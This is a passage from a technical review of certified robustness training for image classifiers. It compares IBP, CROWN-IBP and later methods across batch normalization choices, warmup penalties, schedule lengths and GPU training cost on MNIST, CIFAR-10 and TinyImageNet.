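| Every hidden layer | yes | none | 69.60% | 67.63% | 54.59% |
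| Every hidden layer | yes | tightness | 68.96% | 66.74% | 53.08% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | balance | 69.38% | 66.46% | 53.29% |
| Every hidden layer | no | both | 69.29% | 66.34% | 52.45% |
| Every hidden layer | yes | both | 68.81% | 65.58% | 51.72% |

The standard deviation of verified error between runs was usually 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

On the longer schedule, batch normalization gave the largest single gain, 2.4 of the 3.9 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the hidden fully connected layer. Normalizing only the convolutions lowered the verified error by 0.2 points on the longer schedule and raised it by 0.9 on the shorter one. The researchers don't explain why this layer matters so much. It has by far the most inputs per neuron, so without normalization its intervals widen the most, which may make it the hardest layer to train.

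On its own, IBP initialization raised the verified error from 67.01% to 67.63% on the longer schedule and lowered it by only 0.3 points on the shorter one. With both penalties, the initialization lowered the error from 66.34% to 65.58%. The penalties lowered the error by 2.1 points with the initialization and by 0.7 without it. This fits the way the tightness penalty levels off, since the penalty has little effect unless the network starts with fairly narrow bounds.

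The penalties also seem to need batch normalization. The network without centring or scaling, but apparently with all the other changes, did no better than plain IBP. Shi and colleagues explain that, without normalization, training can satisfy the tightness penalty trivially by making the network's outputs small. Normalization fixes the spread of the values, so the intervals have to become narrower relative to them.

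The gains were split differently on the shorter schedule, where normalization lowered the verified error by only 0.3 points and the initialization and penalties together lowered it by another 1.1. Adding the tightness penalty alone helped more than adding the balance penalty alone, whereas on the longer schedule the balance penalty helped more. This would make sense if wide intervals are the main problem when ε rises quickly, but the differences are close to the variation between runs.

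The changes improve the result on both schedules, but the schedule's length still matters. Shortening it from 160 to 70 epochs raised the verified error by 0.8 points for plain IBP and by 3.2 points for the complete method.

### Sensitivity and other networks

The results don't depend strongly on the weight of the penalties. Shi and colleagues varied λ₀ on the 160-epoch schedule and again trained five networks for each value:

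| λ₀ | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.03% | 66.44% |
| 0.2 | 53.08% | 66.54% |
| 0.5 | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| 1.0 | 50.98% | 65.42% |
| 2.0 | 53.80% | 66.91% |

λ₀ values of 0.5 and 1.0 work about equally well, and even 0.1 is more than a point better than the 67.63% without penalties. At 2.0, the penalties probably restrict the network too much. The researchers used λ₀ = 0.1 throughout for TinyImageNet, which they attribute to its smaller target radius.

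The initialization and penalties also helped at other radii and on other datasets. Both methods in the next table use CNN-7 with batch normalization in every hidden layer, so the difference between the columns is due to those two changes.

| Dataset | Test radius | Verified error, normalization only | Verified error, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.17% | 2.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.61% | 6.90% |
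| MNIST | 0.4 | 12.03% | 11.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 48.75% | 47.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 67.01% | 65.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 76.36% | 75.52% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 82.84% | 82.36% |

The improvements are consistent but modest, from 0.1 to 1.6 points. They don't remove the advantage of linear bounds at the small radius of 2/255, where CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 43.61% when it kept its linear bound to the end of training.

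Networks whose bounds explode more should benefit more from the initialization. Shi and colleagues found some support for this in ResNeXt, a residual network, trained on TinyImageNet. With a 20-epoch ramp, all the changes together lowered its verified error from 87.10% to 85.78%, a larger improvement than for CNN-7 on the same dataset. The initialization helped ResNeXt most in the early epochs.

CROWN-IBP benefits mainly from batch normalization. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 160-epoch schedule, normalizing every hidden layer lowered its verified error from 68.02% to 66.93%. With loss fusion, the error fell from 76.11% to 68.8%. Adding the initialization or the penalties made no significant difference, probably because the linear bounds already reduce both problems.

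### Later variants

Later work has kept these changes and built on them. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) implements the main certified training methods in one library, all with the same initialization, the warmup penalties and full batch normalization. It sets λ₀ to 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.2 for TinyImageNet. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues wrote that all recent works use the initialization and all state-of-the-art methods use the penalties. Their automated search tuned the penalty weight. For CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, a lower weight than in earlier work gave strictly better combinations of standard and certified accuracy, which fits the weak effect Shi and colleagues saw.

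Researchers have changed the details of batch normalization more than those of the other two components. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found two problems in existing code. Programs often split a batch that is too large for memory into parts and add up the gradients, but the existing code computed μ and s separately for each part. Some programs also used different statistics for the ordinary loss and the certified loss within a single update, which in effect evaluates two networks and prevents training on a mixture of the two losses. The researchers' library sets μ and s once per update, from the whole unperturbed batch.

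These corrections alone seem to have little effect. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's published verified error was 6.90%. The same settings gave 6.82% in the new library, and further tuning lowered the error to 6.20%. Other methods compute the statistics for the interval bounds from adversarial examples. Kaulen and colleagues consider it unclear whether any of these choices makes a decisive difference.

Measurements made with the new library also cast doubt on whether inactive neurons are always harmful. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared the share of neurons active on an unperturbed image under IBP and two newer methods: MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with the loss on adversarial examples, and TAPS, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. On MNIST at 0.1, both newer methods left fewer neurons active than IBP but had lower standard and verified errors.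 At 0.3, they left more neurons active than IBP and again did better.

A network may therefore need only as many active neurons as its task requires, and a fixed balance between active and inactive neurons would be a crude way to achieve this. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods kept more neurons active at the large radius. The researchers conclude that a better warmup is still worth seeking, because dead neurons are hard to revive and too many neurons still die in IBP training, even with the penalties.

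They also add a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (ℓ₁ regularization) to reduce overfitting. It complements the warmup penalties, which fall to zero before the full-radius phase. For IBP, the best ℓ₁ coefficient lowered the verified error from 44.55% to 44.01% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 80.96% to 80.18% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest coefficient they tried raised the error from 64.72% to 65.64%, so they left the ℓ₁ penalty out in that setting.

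IBP-R, a regularizer that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes, replaces the IBP loss and is used alongside training on adversarial examples. It is computed from the interval bounds on the ReLU inputs. Because it restricts the weights much less than IBP does, it works best at small radii. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP-R had a verified error of 38.0% at 2/255, compared with 48.7% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP had the lower error, 69.0% compared with 72.1%. The IBP-R figures come from earlier published work, so the two methods may differ in more than the loss.

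De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, introduced ForwAbs, a regularizer that needs even less computation and imitates the effect of the IBP loss with a single pass through the network. They designed it for adversarial training with one-step attacks, which can suddenly leave a network with almost no resistance to stronger attacks such as PGD. ForwAbs can prevent this failure, but it is meant to improve resistance to attacks and doesn't replace the penalties that stabilize the IBP warmup.

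## How verified error changes with schedule length

Gowal and colleagues wrote that the perturbation radius must increase slowly. Later experiments suggest that thousands of epochs are not necessary for IBP on CIFAR-10, although very short schedules raise verified error by a few points.

### Ramps of 10 to 120 epochs

Zhang and colleagues trained nine small and eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with ramps of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs. On MNIST, they used ten small and eight medium-sized networks, ramps of 10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs, and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They ran IBP and CROWN-IBP with κ fixed at 0, falling from 1 to 0, and falling from 1 to 1/2. For each group of networks, they compared the best, median and worst verified errors so that the result would not depend on one carefully tuned network.

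IBP failed to converge on some of the networks when κ was 0 and the ramp was short. The next table shows IBP's verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, apparently with the 120-epoch ramp.

| Networks | κ | Best | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small | 0 | 72.07% | 73.34% | 73.88% |
| Nine small | 1 to 0 | 72.42% | 72.57% | 73.49% |
| Nine small | 1 to 1/2 | 73.88% | 75.16% | 76.93% |
| Eight medium | 0 | 72.75% | 73.23% | 73.82% |
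| Eight medium | 1 to 0 | 72.18% | 72.83% | 74.38% |
| Eight medium | 1 to 1/2 | 74.84% | 75.59% | 97.93% |

This time, all 17 networks trained successfully with κ at 0, and the worst was less than two points behind the best in its group. The earlier failures therefore came from the short ramps, not from the lack of an ordinary loss alone.

But a long ramp didn't guarantee a low verified error. The network with a verified error of 97.93% had a standard error of 54.12%, which is normal for its group. It had learned to classify images, but its interval bounds remained so loose that they certified almost none of them. This differs from the collapse on MNIST without a ramp.

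On MNIST at a small radius, shorter ramps lowered the verified error. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early stopping, which limits overfitting.

Changing the ramp length also changed the effective amount of training. In these experiments, the learning rate halves every ten epochs once the ramp ends, so the full-radius phase is equivalent to at most about 20 epochs at the initial rate, however long it lasts. With ten clean epochs, a 30-epoch ramp gives the equivalent of about 60 epochs at the initial rate, and a 120-epoch ramp gives about 150. Some of the harm from short ramps may therefore come from too little training at a useful learning rate.

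The failures also do not establish a minimum ramp length for IBP. The shortest CIFAR-10 ramp took about 11,700 updates. Shi and colleagues later trained plain IBP with κ at 0 and a ramp of only 20 epochs, or about 7,800 updates. Over five runs without batch normalization, the verified error averaged 70.18% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, so no run failed. They used a different network, half the initial learning rate and gradient clipping, and their ramp rose exponentially for its first quarter. Any of these differences could explain why the shorter ramp worked.

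### The corrected baseline for plain IBP

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues reached a verified error of 65.58% (65.03% in the best run) in 160 epochs with all their changes. Earlier CROWN-IBP results were higher, at 66.62% after 2,000 epochs and 66.94% after 3,200.

Part of that improvement came from the changes themselves, so plain IBP is a better test of whether the old schedules had to be so long. However, the best-known result for plain IBP is misleading.

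Gowal and colleagues published a verified error of 68.44% for 3,200 epochs, but they needed an additional loss on PGD examples to reach it. Without that loss, the error was 73.52% when verified with IBP, or 72.91% with the slower solvers, so the additional loss accounts for about five points.

This correction reverses the comparison with shorter training. Plain IBP without batch normalization reached a verified error of 69.43% in the 160-epoch experiments of Shi and colleagues, which is a point worse than the published 3,200-epoch figure but four points better than the corrected one.

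### Plain IBP after 70, 160 and 3,200 epochs

All runs in the next table use plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without batch normalization, on networks with the same layer widths. The first row is the corrected original result. The other 3,200-epoch results come from Zhang and colleagues, and the results for shorter schedules are averages over five runs by Shi and colleagues.

| κ | Epochs | Batch size | Updates | Verified error |
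|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1/2 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 100,000 | 73.52% |
| 1 to 1/2 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 156,000 | 72.68% |
| 0 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 156,000 | 71.22% |
| 1 to 0 | 3,200 | 1,024 | 156,000 | 70.81% |
| 0 | 160 | 128 | 63,000 | 69.43% |
| 0 | 70 | 128 | 27,000 | 70.18% |

The fairest comparison is between the three runs with κ at 0. The 160-epoch runs had lower verified error than the 3,200-epoch run, and lower standard error (57.08% against 59.41%). Even the 70-epoch runs had lower verified error than the 3,200-epoch run, with almost the same standard error (59.33%).

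The difference of 1.8 points probably isn't due to chance, because verified errors changed by about half a point when Zhang and colleagues repeated their best CROWN-IBP runs on different hardware. The training radius probably doesn't explain it either. The long runs trained at 8.8/255 and the short ones at 8/255, but Shi and colleagues found that the larger radius made little difference on CIFAR-10.

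The table shows that unmodified IBP could match its 3,200-epoch results with a twentieth of the epochs or fewer, without better initialization or penalties. It can't show that shorter training is better in itself, because the shape of the ramp, the learning rate schedule and the batch size also changed.

Much of the apparent saving comes from counting epochs rather than updates. The original recipe used 20 times as many epochs as the 160-epoch schedule, but only 1.6 times as many updates.

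The original team's 350-epoch run, which had a verified error of 71.70%, shows the same problem. It used small batches, so it made 350,000 updates, three and a half times as many as the 3,200-epoch schedule. It is unclear whether this run included the additional PGD loss. If it did, the 3,200-epoch schedule's verified error was about three percentage points lower, and if it didn't, almost two points higher.

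The number of updates doesn't fully explain the results, because the 70-epoch runs did well with the fewest updates. Large batches may also hurt performance, since Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that they worsened the results of certified training. The long schedule may therefore have partly made up for a large batch size chosen to suit the hardware.

### Medium-sized networks after 200 and 3,200 epochs

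Zhang and colleagues also trained the original paper's medium-sized network for 3,200 epochs. One of the eight medium-sized networks in their 200-epoch experiments has the same layers. The next table compares the median of those eight with the long run, again for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| κ | Median of eight networks, 200 epochs | Original medium network, 3,200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.23% | 71.98% |
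| 1 to 0 | 72.83% | 72.60% |
| 1 to 1/2 | 75.59% | 73.58% |

Training for sixteen times as many epochs lowered the verified error by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The long runs used larger batches, so the number of updates only doubled. They also trained at a radius 10% above the test radius, whereas the short runs trained at the test radius.

CROWN-IBP seems to have benefited slightly more from the long schedule. With κ at 0, its verified error was 71.61% for the median 200-epoch network and 69.00% for the 3,200-epoch one. With κ falling to 1/2, the figures were 74.69% and 71.55%.

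The long schedule gave better results for these networks, but some other choices had at least as large an effect. For example, changing the final value of κ from 1/2 to 0 lowered the median IBP error of the 200-epoch networks by 2.8 points.

### Other radii and datasets

The 160-epoch schedule also did well at other radii. The next table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those from Zhang and colleagues' 3,200-epoch runs, using the best of their three κ settings in each case. The 160-epoch results come from Shi and colleagues, who normalized every hidden layer.

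| Test radius | IBP, 3,200 epochs | IBP with normalization, 160 epochs | CROWN-IBP, 3,200 epochs | IBP with all changes, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.19% | 48.75% | 46.03% | 47.15% |
| 8/255 | 70.81% | 67.01% | 66.94% | 65.58% |
| 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.36% | 76.80% | 75.52% |

The improved IBP method has a higher verified error than CROWN-IBP only at 2/255. The longer schedule isn't the reason, because CROWN-IBP reached an even lower verified error, 43.61%, in Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch experiments when they kept its linear bound until the end of training.

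On MNIST at ε = 0.4, IBP with normalization alone reached 12.03% verified error after 70 epochs, about the same as CROWN-IBP's 12.06% after 200. The 70-epoch schedule had no clean phase, and its 20-epoch ramp took about 4,700 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original MNIST recipe.

The saving in epochs was also large on TinyImageNet. IBP with all the changes reached a verified error of 82.36% after 80 epochs, whereas the best earlier result was 84.14% after 800. Plain IBP with full normalization also beat the earlier result, at 82.84%. Some of the improvement may come from larger images, because Shi and colleagues kept the full 64 × 64 pixels, while Xu and colleagues cropped the images to 56 × 56.

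### What the next 90 epochs buy

Although 3,200 epochs were not necessary, 70 were too few for the best results. Shi and colleagues compared schedules of 70 and 160 epochs on CNN-7 and two residual networks, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, all three with batch normalization in every hidden layer. The table gives average verified errors on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Method | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
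|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | Plain IBP | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| CNN-7 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 71.29% | 69.67% |
| CNN-7 | IBP with all changes | 68.81% | 65.58% |
| Wide-ResNet | Plain IBP | 69.77% | 67.45% |
| Wide-ResNet | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 71.82% | 70.07% |
| Wide-ResNet | IBP with all changes | 68.71% | 65.91% |
| ResNeXt | Plain IBP | 71.19% | 68.28% |
| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 72.50% | 71.26% |
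| ResNeXt | IBP with all changes | 70.62% | 66.91% |

The extra 90 epochs lowered IBP's verified error by 2.3 to 3.7 points, more than the initialization and penalties achieved together. On all three architectures, plain IBP after 160 epochs was better than IBP with all the changes after 70.

Standard error improved as well. For plain IBP on CNN-7, it fell from 58.72% to 53.80%, so the longer schedule didn't increase certified accuracy by reducing accuracy on unperturbed images. The gain without batch normalization was only 0.8 points, so normalization seems to make the additional training more effective.

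Loss fusion provides the clearest evidence for a long schedule. On CNN-7, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a verified error of 69.67% after 160 epochs, about three points above the 66.62% that Xu and colleagues reached after 2,000. Xu and colleagues' network was less fully normalized, which makes the gap harder to attribute to anything but the schedule. Shi and colleagues also conclude that this variant usually needs more epochs to do well.

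CROWN-IBP without loss fusion did not need a long schedule. With full normalization, its verified error was 66.93% after 160 epochs, almost the same as the unnormalized network's 66.94% after 3,200 epochs.

An independent replication by Kaulen and colleagues agrees with this. They retrained CROWN-IBP in their own library with the settings of the short schedule and certified the networks with CROWN. The verified error was 66.87% at 8/255 and 46.03% at 2/255. The 2/255 figure is the same as after 3,200 epochs, but the standard error, measured on unperturbed images, was about four points higher (32.74% compared with 28.48%). The networks and the κ schedules also differed, so the shorter schedule may not be the cause of this increase.

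Networks made of ℓ∞-distance neurons depend more on long training. When Shi and colleagues shortened the 800-epoch schedule for these networks to 160 epochs, reducing each phase in proportion, the verified error at 8/255 rose from 64.90% to 68.44%. That schedule also gradually changes how each neuron measures distance, so shortening it affects this change as well as the radius.

### Separating the ramp from total training

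Increasing CIFAR-10 training from 70 to 160 epochs lengthened the ramp, during which the radius grows, from 20 epochs to 80 and the full-radius phase from 49 to 79. It also kept the initial learning rate until epoch 120 instead of epoch 50. Comparing the two schedules can't separate the effects of these three changes.

The TinyImageNet comparison is cleaner because Shi and colleagues changed only the ramp length. Both schedules have one clean epoch and 80 epochs in total, and their learning rates drop at the same epochs. Lengthening the ramp from 10 to 20 epochs shortens the full-radius phase from 69 to 59.

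| Network | Method | 10-epoch ramp | 20-epoch ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | Plain IBP | 82.92% | 82.84% |
| CNN-7 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 82.81% | 83.35% |
| CNN-7 | IBP with all changes | 82.45% | 82.36% |
| Wide-ResNet | Plain IBP | 83.00% | 83.17% |
| Wide-ResNet | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 83.65% | 83.08% |
| Wide-ResNet | IBP with all changes | 82.49% | 82.75% |
| ResNeXt | Plain IBP | 87.15% | 87.10% |
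| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 89.11% | 86.43% |
| ResNeXt | IBP with all changes | 85.77% | 85.78% |

For IBP, the longer ramp changed the verified error by less than 0.3 points, with no consistent direction. Only CROWN-IBP on ResNeXt improved clearly, with verified error falling by 2.7 points. ResNeXt also has the highest errors in the table, and its bounds explode more at initialization, so a fast ramp may work less well for it.

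This test uses a radius of only 1/255. At 8/255, the intervals start eight times as wide for the same weights, so a 10-epoch ramp might cause more problems. Still, the result shows that once a ramp is long enough for training to succeed, shortening the full-radius phase to extend the ramp does not necessarily help.

### Schedules since 2022

Newer methods have kept the short schedule and changed the loss. SABR (2023) passes a smaller box through the network instead of the full perturbation ball. The box is a fraction τ of the full size, and a PGD attack determines its position. MTL-IBP keeps the full box and adds an attack-based loss. Both methods, like the recipes in CTBENCH, raise the perturbation radius exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that.

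The total length has stayed in the hundreds of epochs. Kaulen and colleagues took their epoch counts from the paper that introduced MTL-IBP: 70 for MNIST, 160 for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, 260 for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, and 160 for TinyImageNet.

Most authors adopted the phase lengths along with the rest of the recipe, and used at most one clean epoch. Kaulen and colleagues instead used an automated search to choose the phase lengths together with κ, the learning rate, the training radius and the settings of each method. The clean phase could last from zero to five epochs, and the ramp from ten epochs to three quarters of training.

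It looked for networks with both low standard error and low verified error. Improving one usually worsens the other, so the result is a set of good compromises rather than a single best network. For each method, the researchers list the settings of two or three of these networks, including the one with the lowest standard error and the one with the lowest verified error. The next table gives the range of ramp lengths among the listed networks, in epochs.

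| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (160 epochs in total) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (260 in total) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (160 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67–89 | 129–163 | 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 | 111–162 | 59–65 |
| SABR | 104–108 | 102–147 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 | 111–160 | 86–87 |

These ramps are long compared with the 20 epochs that had been enough to train IBP at 8/255. The search allowed a ten-epoch ramp, but every listed setting at that radius has a ramp of at least 102 epochs. Because the total number of epochs was fixed, each extra epoch of ramp left one fewer at full radius, a tradeoff that was evidently worthwhile on CIFAR-10.

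### Longer warmups and the ordinary loss

For IBP, the search favoured longer warmups and more weight on the ordinary loss. The table below lists the settings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues define the final κ as a fraction of the initial κ, and the table gives the product of the two.

| Clean phase | Ramp | Initial κ | Final κ | Training radius | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
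| 3 epochs | 148 epochs | 0.96 | 0.72 | 8.1/255 | 37.80% | 71.67% |
| 2 epochs | 129 epochs | 0.70 | 0.50 | 8/255 | 43.13% | 67.17% |
| 4 epochs | 163 epochs | 0.71 | 0.46 | 11.7/255 | 49.02% | 64.65% |

The final κ of 0.50 in the middle row is the value the original recipe often used, whereas Shi and colleagues kept κ at 0 throughout. The network with the lowest verified error has the longest ramp in the table, but its radius also has to rise almost 50% further.

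Another IBP network from the same search had a standard error of 47.41%, almost four percentage points below the 51.06% of Shi and colleagues' best 160-epoch run. The two networks had about the same verified error, at 64.91% and 65.03% respectively. The tuned network trained for 100 more epochs, and the researchers checked it with a complete verifier, which can certify images that IBP misses. The change in κ probably lowered the standard error, since Kaulen and colleagues found κ to be one of the most influential settings for IBP on every benchmark they analysed.

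The search's warmups were longer in epochs but not in updates. The search used batches of 512 images, so its 163-epoch ramp took about 16,000 updates, while the 80-epoch ramp in the 160-epoch schedule took about 31,000. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, which could explain why the search produced a ramp that lasted more epochs.

### Ramps for SABR and MTL-IBP

SABR also improved with longer ramps on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, all three listed settings spend about two thirds of training on the ramp. A network trained with one of these settings has a standard error of 18.04% and a verified error of 35.89%, compared with 20.76% and 37.16% in the original SABR paper.

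On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found that shorter ramps helped SABR. The three settings they list have ramps of 25, 36 and 44 epochs, after one or two clean epochs. The setting with the 36-epoch ramp has a standard error of 57.90% and a verified error of 72.58%, far below the originally published 71.15% and 79.54%. The ramp alone can't explain such a large improvement, because the search also changed the attack, the optimizer and the training radius.

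TinyImageNet doesn't seem to require short ramps, because MTL-IBP did best there with a clean phase of five epochs and a ramp of 86 or 87. SABR's smaller box may explain the difference. In the listed TinyImageNet settings, τ is only 0.001 or 0.002, so the intervals remain very narrow even when the radius reaches its target. MTL-IBP gives the certified loss a similarly small weight but computes it on the full box, so wide intervals could still disturb early training. Neither set of runs tests this explanation.

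For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the longer clean phase mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the better results to the additional clean epochs, and all three listed settings use four or five. A few epochs of ordinary training are a small addition to a 160-epoch schedule, but earlier researchers had rarely tried more than one.

These lengths are less certain than they look. The researchers trained each configuration only once during the search, and when they repeated training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. They also tuned on the test set, as is common practice, and results were generally worse when they tuned on separate CIFAR-10 validation images instead. Most importantly, they changed many settings at once, so the search can identify schedules that work well with the other settings but can't measure the effect of ten more ramp epochs alone.

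## How much of the training cost came from the schedule

Training time is the number of epochs, which the schedule sets, multiplied by the time per epoch, which depends largely on the training method. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10, most of the extra computation came from the schedule. CROWN-IBP used the same number of epochs, but its slower steps accounted for a larger share of the computation.

### Time per epoch

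Gowal and colleagues timed four training methods on their small MNIST network, using a single graphics processor (GPU), a Titan Xp.

| Training method | Time per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 s | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 s | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training with seven PGD steps | 8.5 s | 5.7 |
| Linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues | about 120 s | 80 |

When measured, an IBP epoch took less than three times as long as an ordinary epoch, even though IBP adds two passes through the network to the ordinary one. This is probably because some of the work, such as loading images, doesn't depend on the number of passes.

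The linear relaxation took 34 times as long per epoch as IBP, even with random projections that replace part of its calculation with an estimate that takes less computation. The gap was wider on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network in 1,407 seconds with IBP and 51,145 seconds with the linear relaxation. The relaxation took 156 times as long as IBP on one MNIST network.

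These figures help explain why thousands of epochs could seem acceptable in 2018. If both CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs, like the other experiments on that network, 3,200 epochs of IBP would take about 6 hours, compared with 14 hours for 200 epochs of the linear relaxation.

Shi and colleagues later timed larger networks on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The table gives seconds per epoch. The last two columns apply only during the warmup, since both methods use plain IBP once the radius reaches its target.

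| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | IBP with regularizers | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 64.0 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 43.7 | 114.7 | 134.7 | 170.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 38.7 | 102.7 | 129.6 | 183.3 |
| TinyImageNet, CNN-7 | 282.2 | 431.4 | 500.4 | 663.8 |
| TinyImageNet, Wide-ResNet | 270.2 | 399.8 | 464.6 | 592.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNeXt | 197.2 | 430.5 | 626.3 | 883.1 |

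An IBP epoch takes 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one. The regularizers add 16% to 45% to the time of an IBP epoch, and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion adds 43% to 105%.

The differences are smaller over a whole run. With the 160-epoch schedule on CNN-7, plain IBP takes 8,748 seconds, IBP with the regularizers takes 9,512, and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion takes 10,641. The regularizers add 9% to the training time of plain IBP, bringing it to a little under three hours. Shi and colleagues estimated these totals by multiplying the time per epoch in each phase by the length of the phase.

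### Splitting the cost of a 3,200-epoch run

Zhang and colleagues took 40,496 seconds on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs to train the original paper's largest network on CIFAR-10 with IBP. Shi and colleagues list this as a 3,200-epoch run. The total is 161,984 GPU-seconds (45 GPU-hours), or 50.6 GPU-seconds per epoch.

A natural baseline is 160 epochs of ordinary training on CNN-7, which would take 160 × 30.0 = 4,800 GPU-seconds. The ratio between the two costs is

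161,984 / 4,800 = (3,200 / 160) × (50.6 / 30.0) ≈ 20 × 1.7 ≈ 34.

The long schedule multiplied training time by 20 and the slower step multiplied it by 1.7, for a total factor of 34. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, the schedule accounts for ln 20 / ln 34, or about 85%, of the increase.

The schedule's share of the added seconds would be less informative because it depends on which change comes first. Lengthening ordinary training to 3,200 epochs adds 91,200 GPU-seconds, and switching to IBP then adds 65,984, so the schedule accounts for 58% of the increase. If we switch to IBP first, that adds only about 3,300 GPU-seconds, and the schedule accounts for 98%.

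The two measurements come from slightly different networks and setups. The 160-epoch experiments ran on one GPU and used a network with batch normalization after every hidden layer, while the long run used four GPUs, which have to exchange data at every step. These differences seem to matter little for IBP. With 320 clean epochs at 30.0 seconds each and 2,880 other epochs at 54.8 seconds each, the long run should take about 167,400 GPU-seconds, within 4% of the measured time.

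The choice of 160 epochs for ordinary training matters more, because others might use more or fewer. The schedule's share is 88% with a baseline of 70 epochs and 73% with 800. The two factors would be equal only if ordinary training took about 1,900 epochs.

### Where the step mattered more

The next table compares other CIFAR-10 runs with the same baseline of 160 ordinary epochs. In each row, the total ratio is the product of the two factors.

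| Training run | Epochs | GPU-seconds | Total ratio | Factor from epochs | Factor from time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3,200 | 161,984 | 33.7 | 20 | 1.7 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 3,200 | 365,152 | 76.1 | 20 | 3.8 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 209,448 | 43.6 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| IBP with all changes | 160 | 9,512 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |

For CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, the schedule's share on the logarithmic scale falls to 69%. The average epoch took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary one, although CROWN-IBP computes its linear bounds only during the ramp, which is half of the schedule. If the other epochs took as long as in the single-GPU measurements, each ramp epoch took about 178 GPU-seconds, or six times as long as an ordinary epoch. The backward pass accounts for most of this.

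The factor of 3.5 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion is probably too high. It implies an average of 105 GPU-seconds per epoch, but the slowest phase took 78.5 seconds per epoch on a single GPU. Older code or poor use of the four GPUs could explain the difference. With the single-GPU times and 100 clean epochs, the same 2,000-epoch schedule would take about 126,000 GPU-seconds, and the schedule's share would rise from 67% to 77%.

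The short schedule reduced the GPU time for IBP training from 161,984 to 9,512 seconds, a factor of 17. This reduction came entirely from the schedule, as the average epoch took longer (59.5 GPU-seconds instead of 50.6) because of the regularizers and the differences between the setups. Compared with CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, GPU time fell by a factor of 38. The number of epochs fell by a factor of 20, and the time per epoch nearly halved because the new method uses no linear bounds.

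Shi and colleagues put the total saving over the best earlier or concurrent methods at 20 to 60 times. The upper end is the saving over CROWN-IBP with the ParamRamp activation function. Lyu and colleagues reported that ParamRamp made CROWN-IBP 51% slower and IBP 9% slower. Applying the 51% slowdown to the 3,200-epoch run gives about 551,000 GPU-seconds, or 58 times the GPU time of the short schedule. This is an estimate from two papers, not a measured training time.

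### Total computation and elapsed time

The 160-epoch schedule processes 8 million images, compared with 160 million in the original CIFAR-10 recipe. Because its batches are smaller, it still takes about 62,500 steps, or sequential updates, compared with 100,000 in the original.

Total computation depends on the number of images processed, because each image requires the same passes through the network whatever the batch size. This computation largely determines the electricity used and the cost of renting hardware. On a single GPU that is already at full capacity, it also determines the elapsed time, since doubling the batch size roughly doubles the time per batch.

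Processors can work on different parts of a batch at the same time, so a larger batch spread over more processors takes roughly as long as a small batch on one. Elapsed time therefore depends mainly on the number of steps.

Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. If they divided each batch of 1,600 images equally, every core handled 50 images per step. Their alternative 350-epoch run used batches of 50 images and took 350,000 steps. If communication between the cores took no time, the longer run on 32 cores would process nine times as many images in less than a third of the time the shorter run would need on one core. A long schedule with large batches may therefore suit a laboratory with many processors, but it would take a long time for a group with only one GPU.

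The split between schedule and step time changes if the hardware can process the larger batches in the same time as smaller ones. The original recipe then takes 1.6 times as many steps as 160 epochs of ordinary training, and each step takes about 1.7 times as long. Training therefore takes 2.7 times as long overall, and the schedule accounts for slightly less than half of that ratio on a logarithmic scale.

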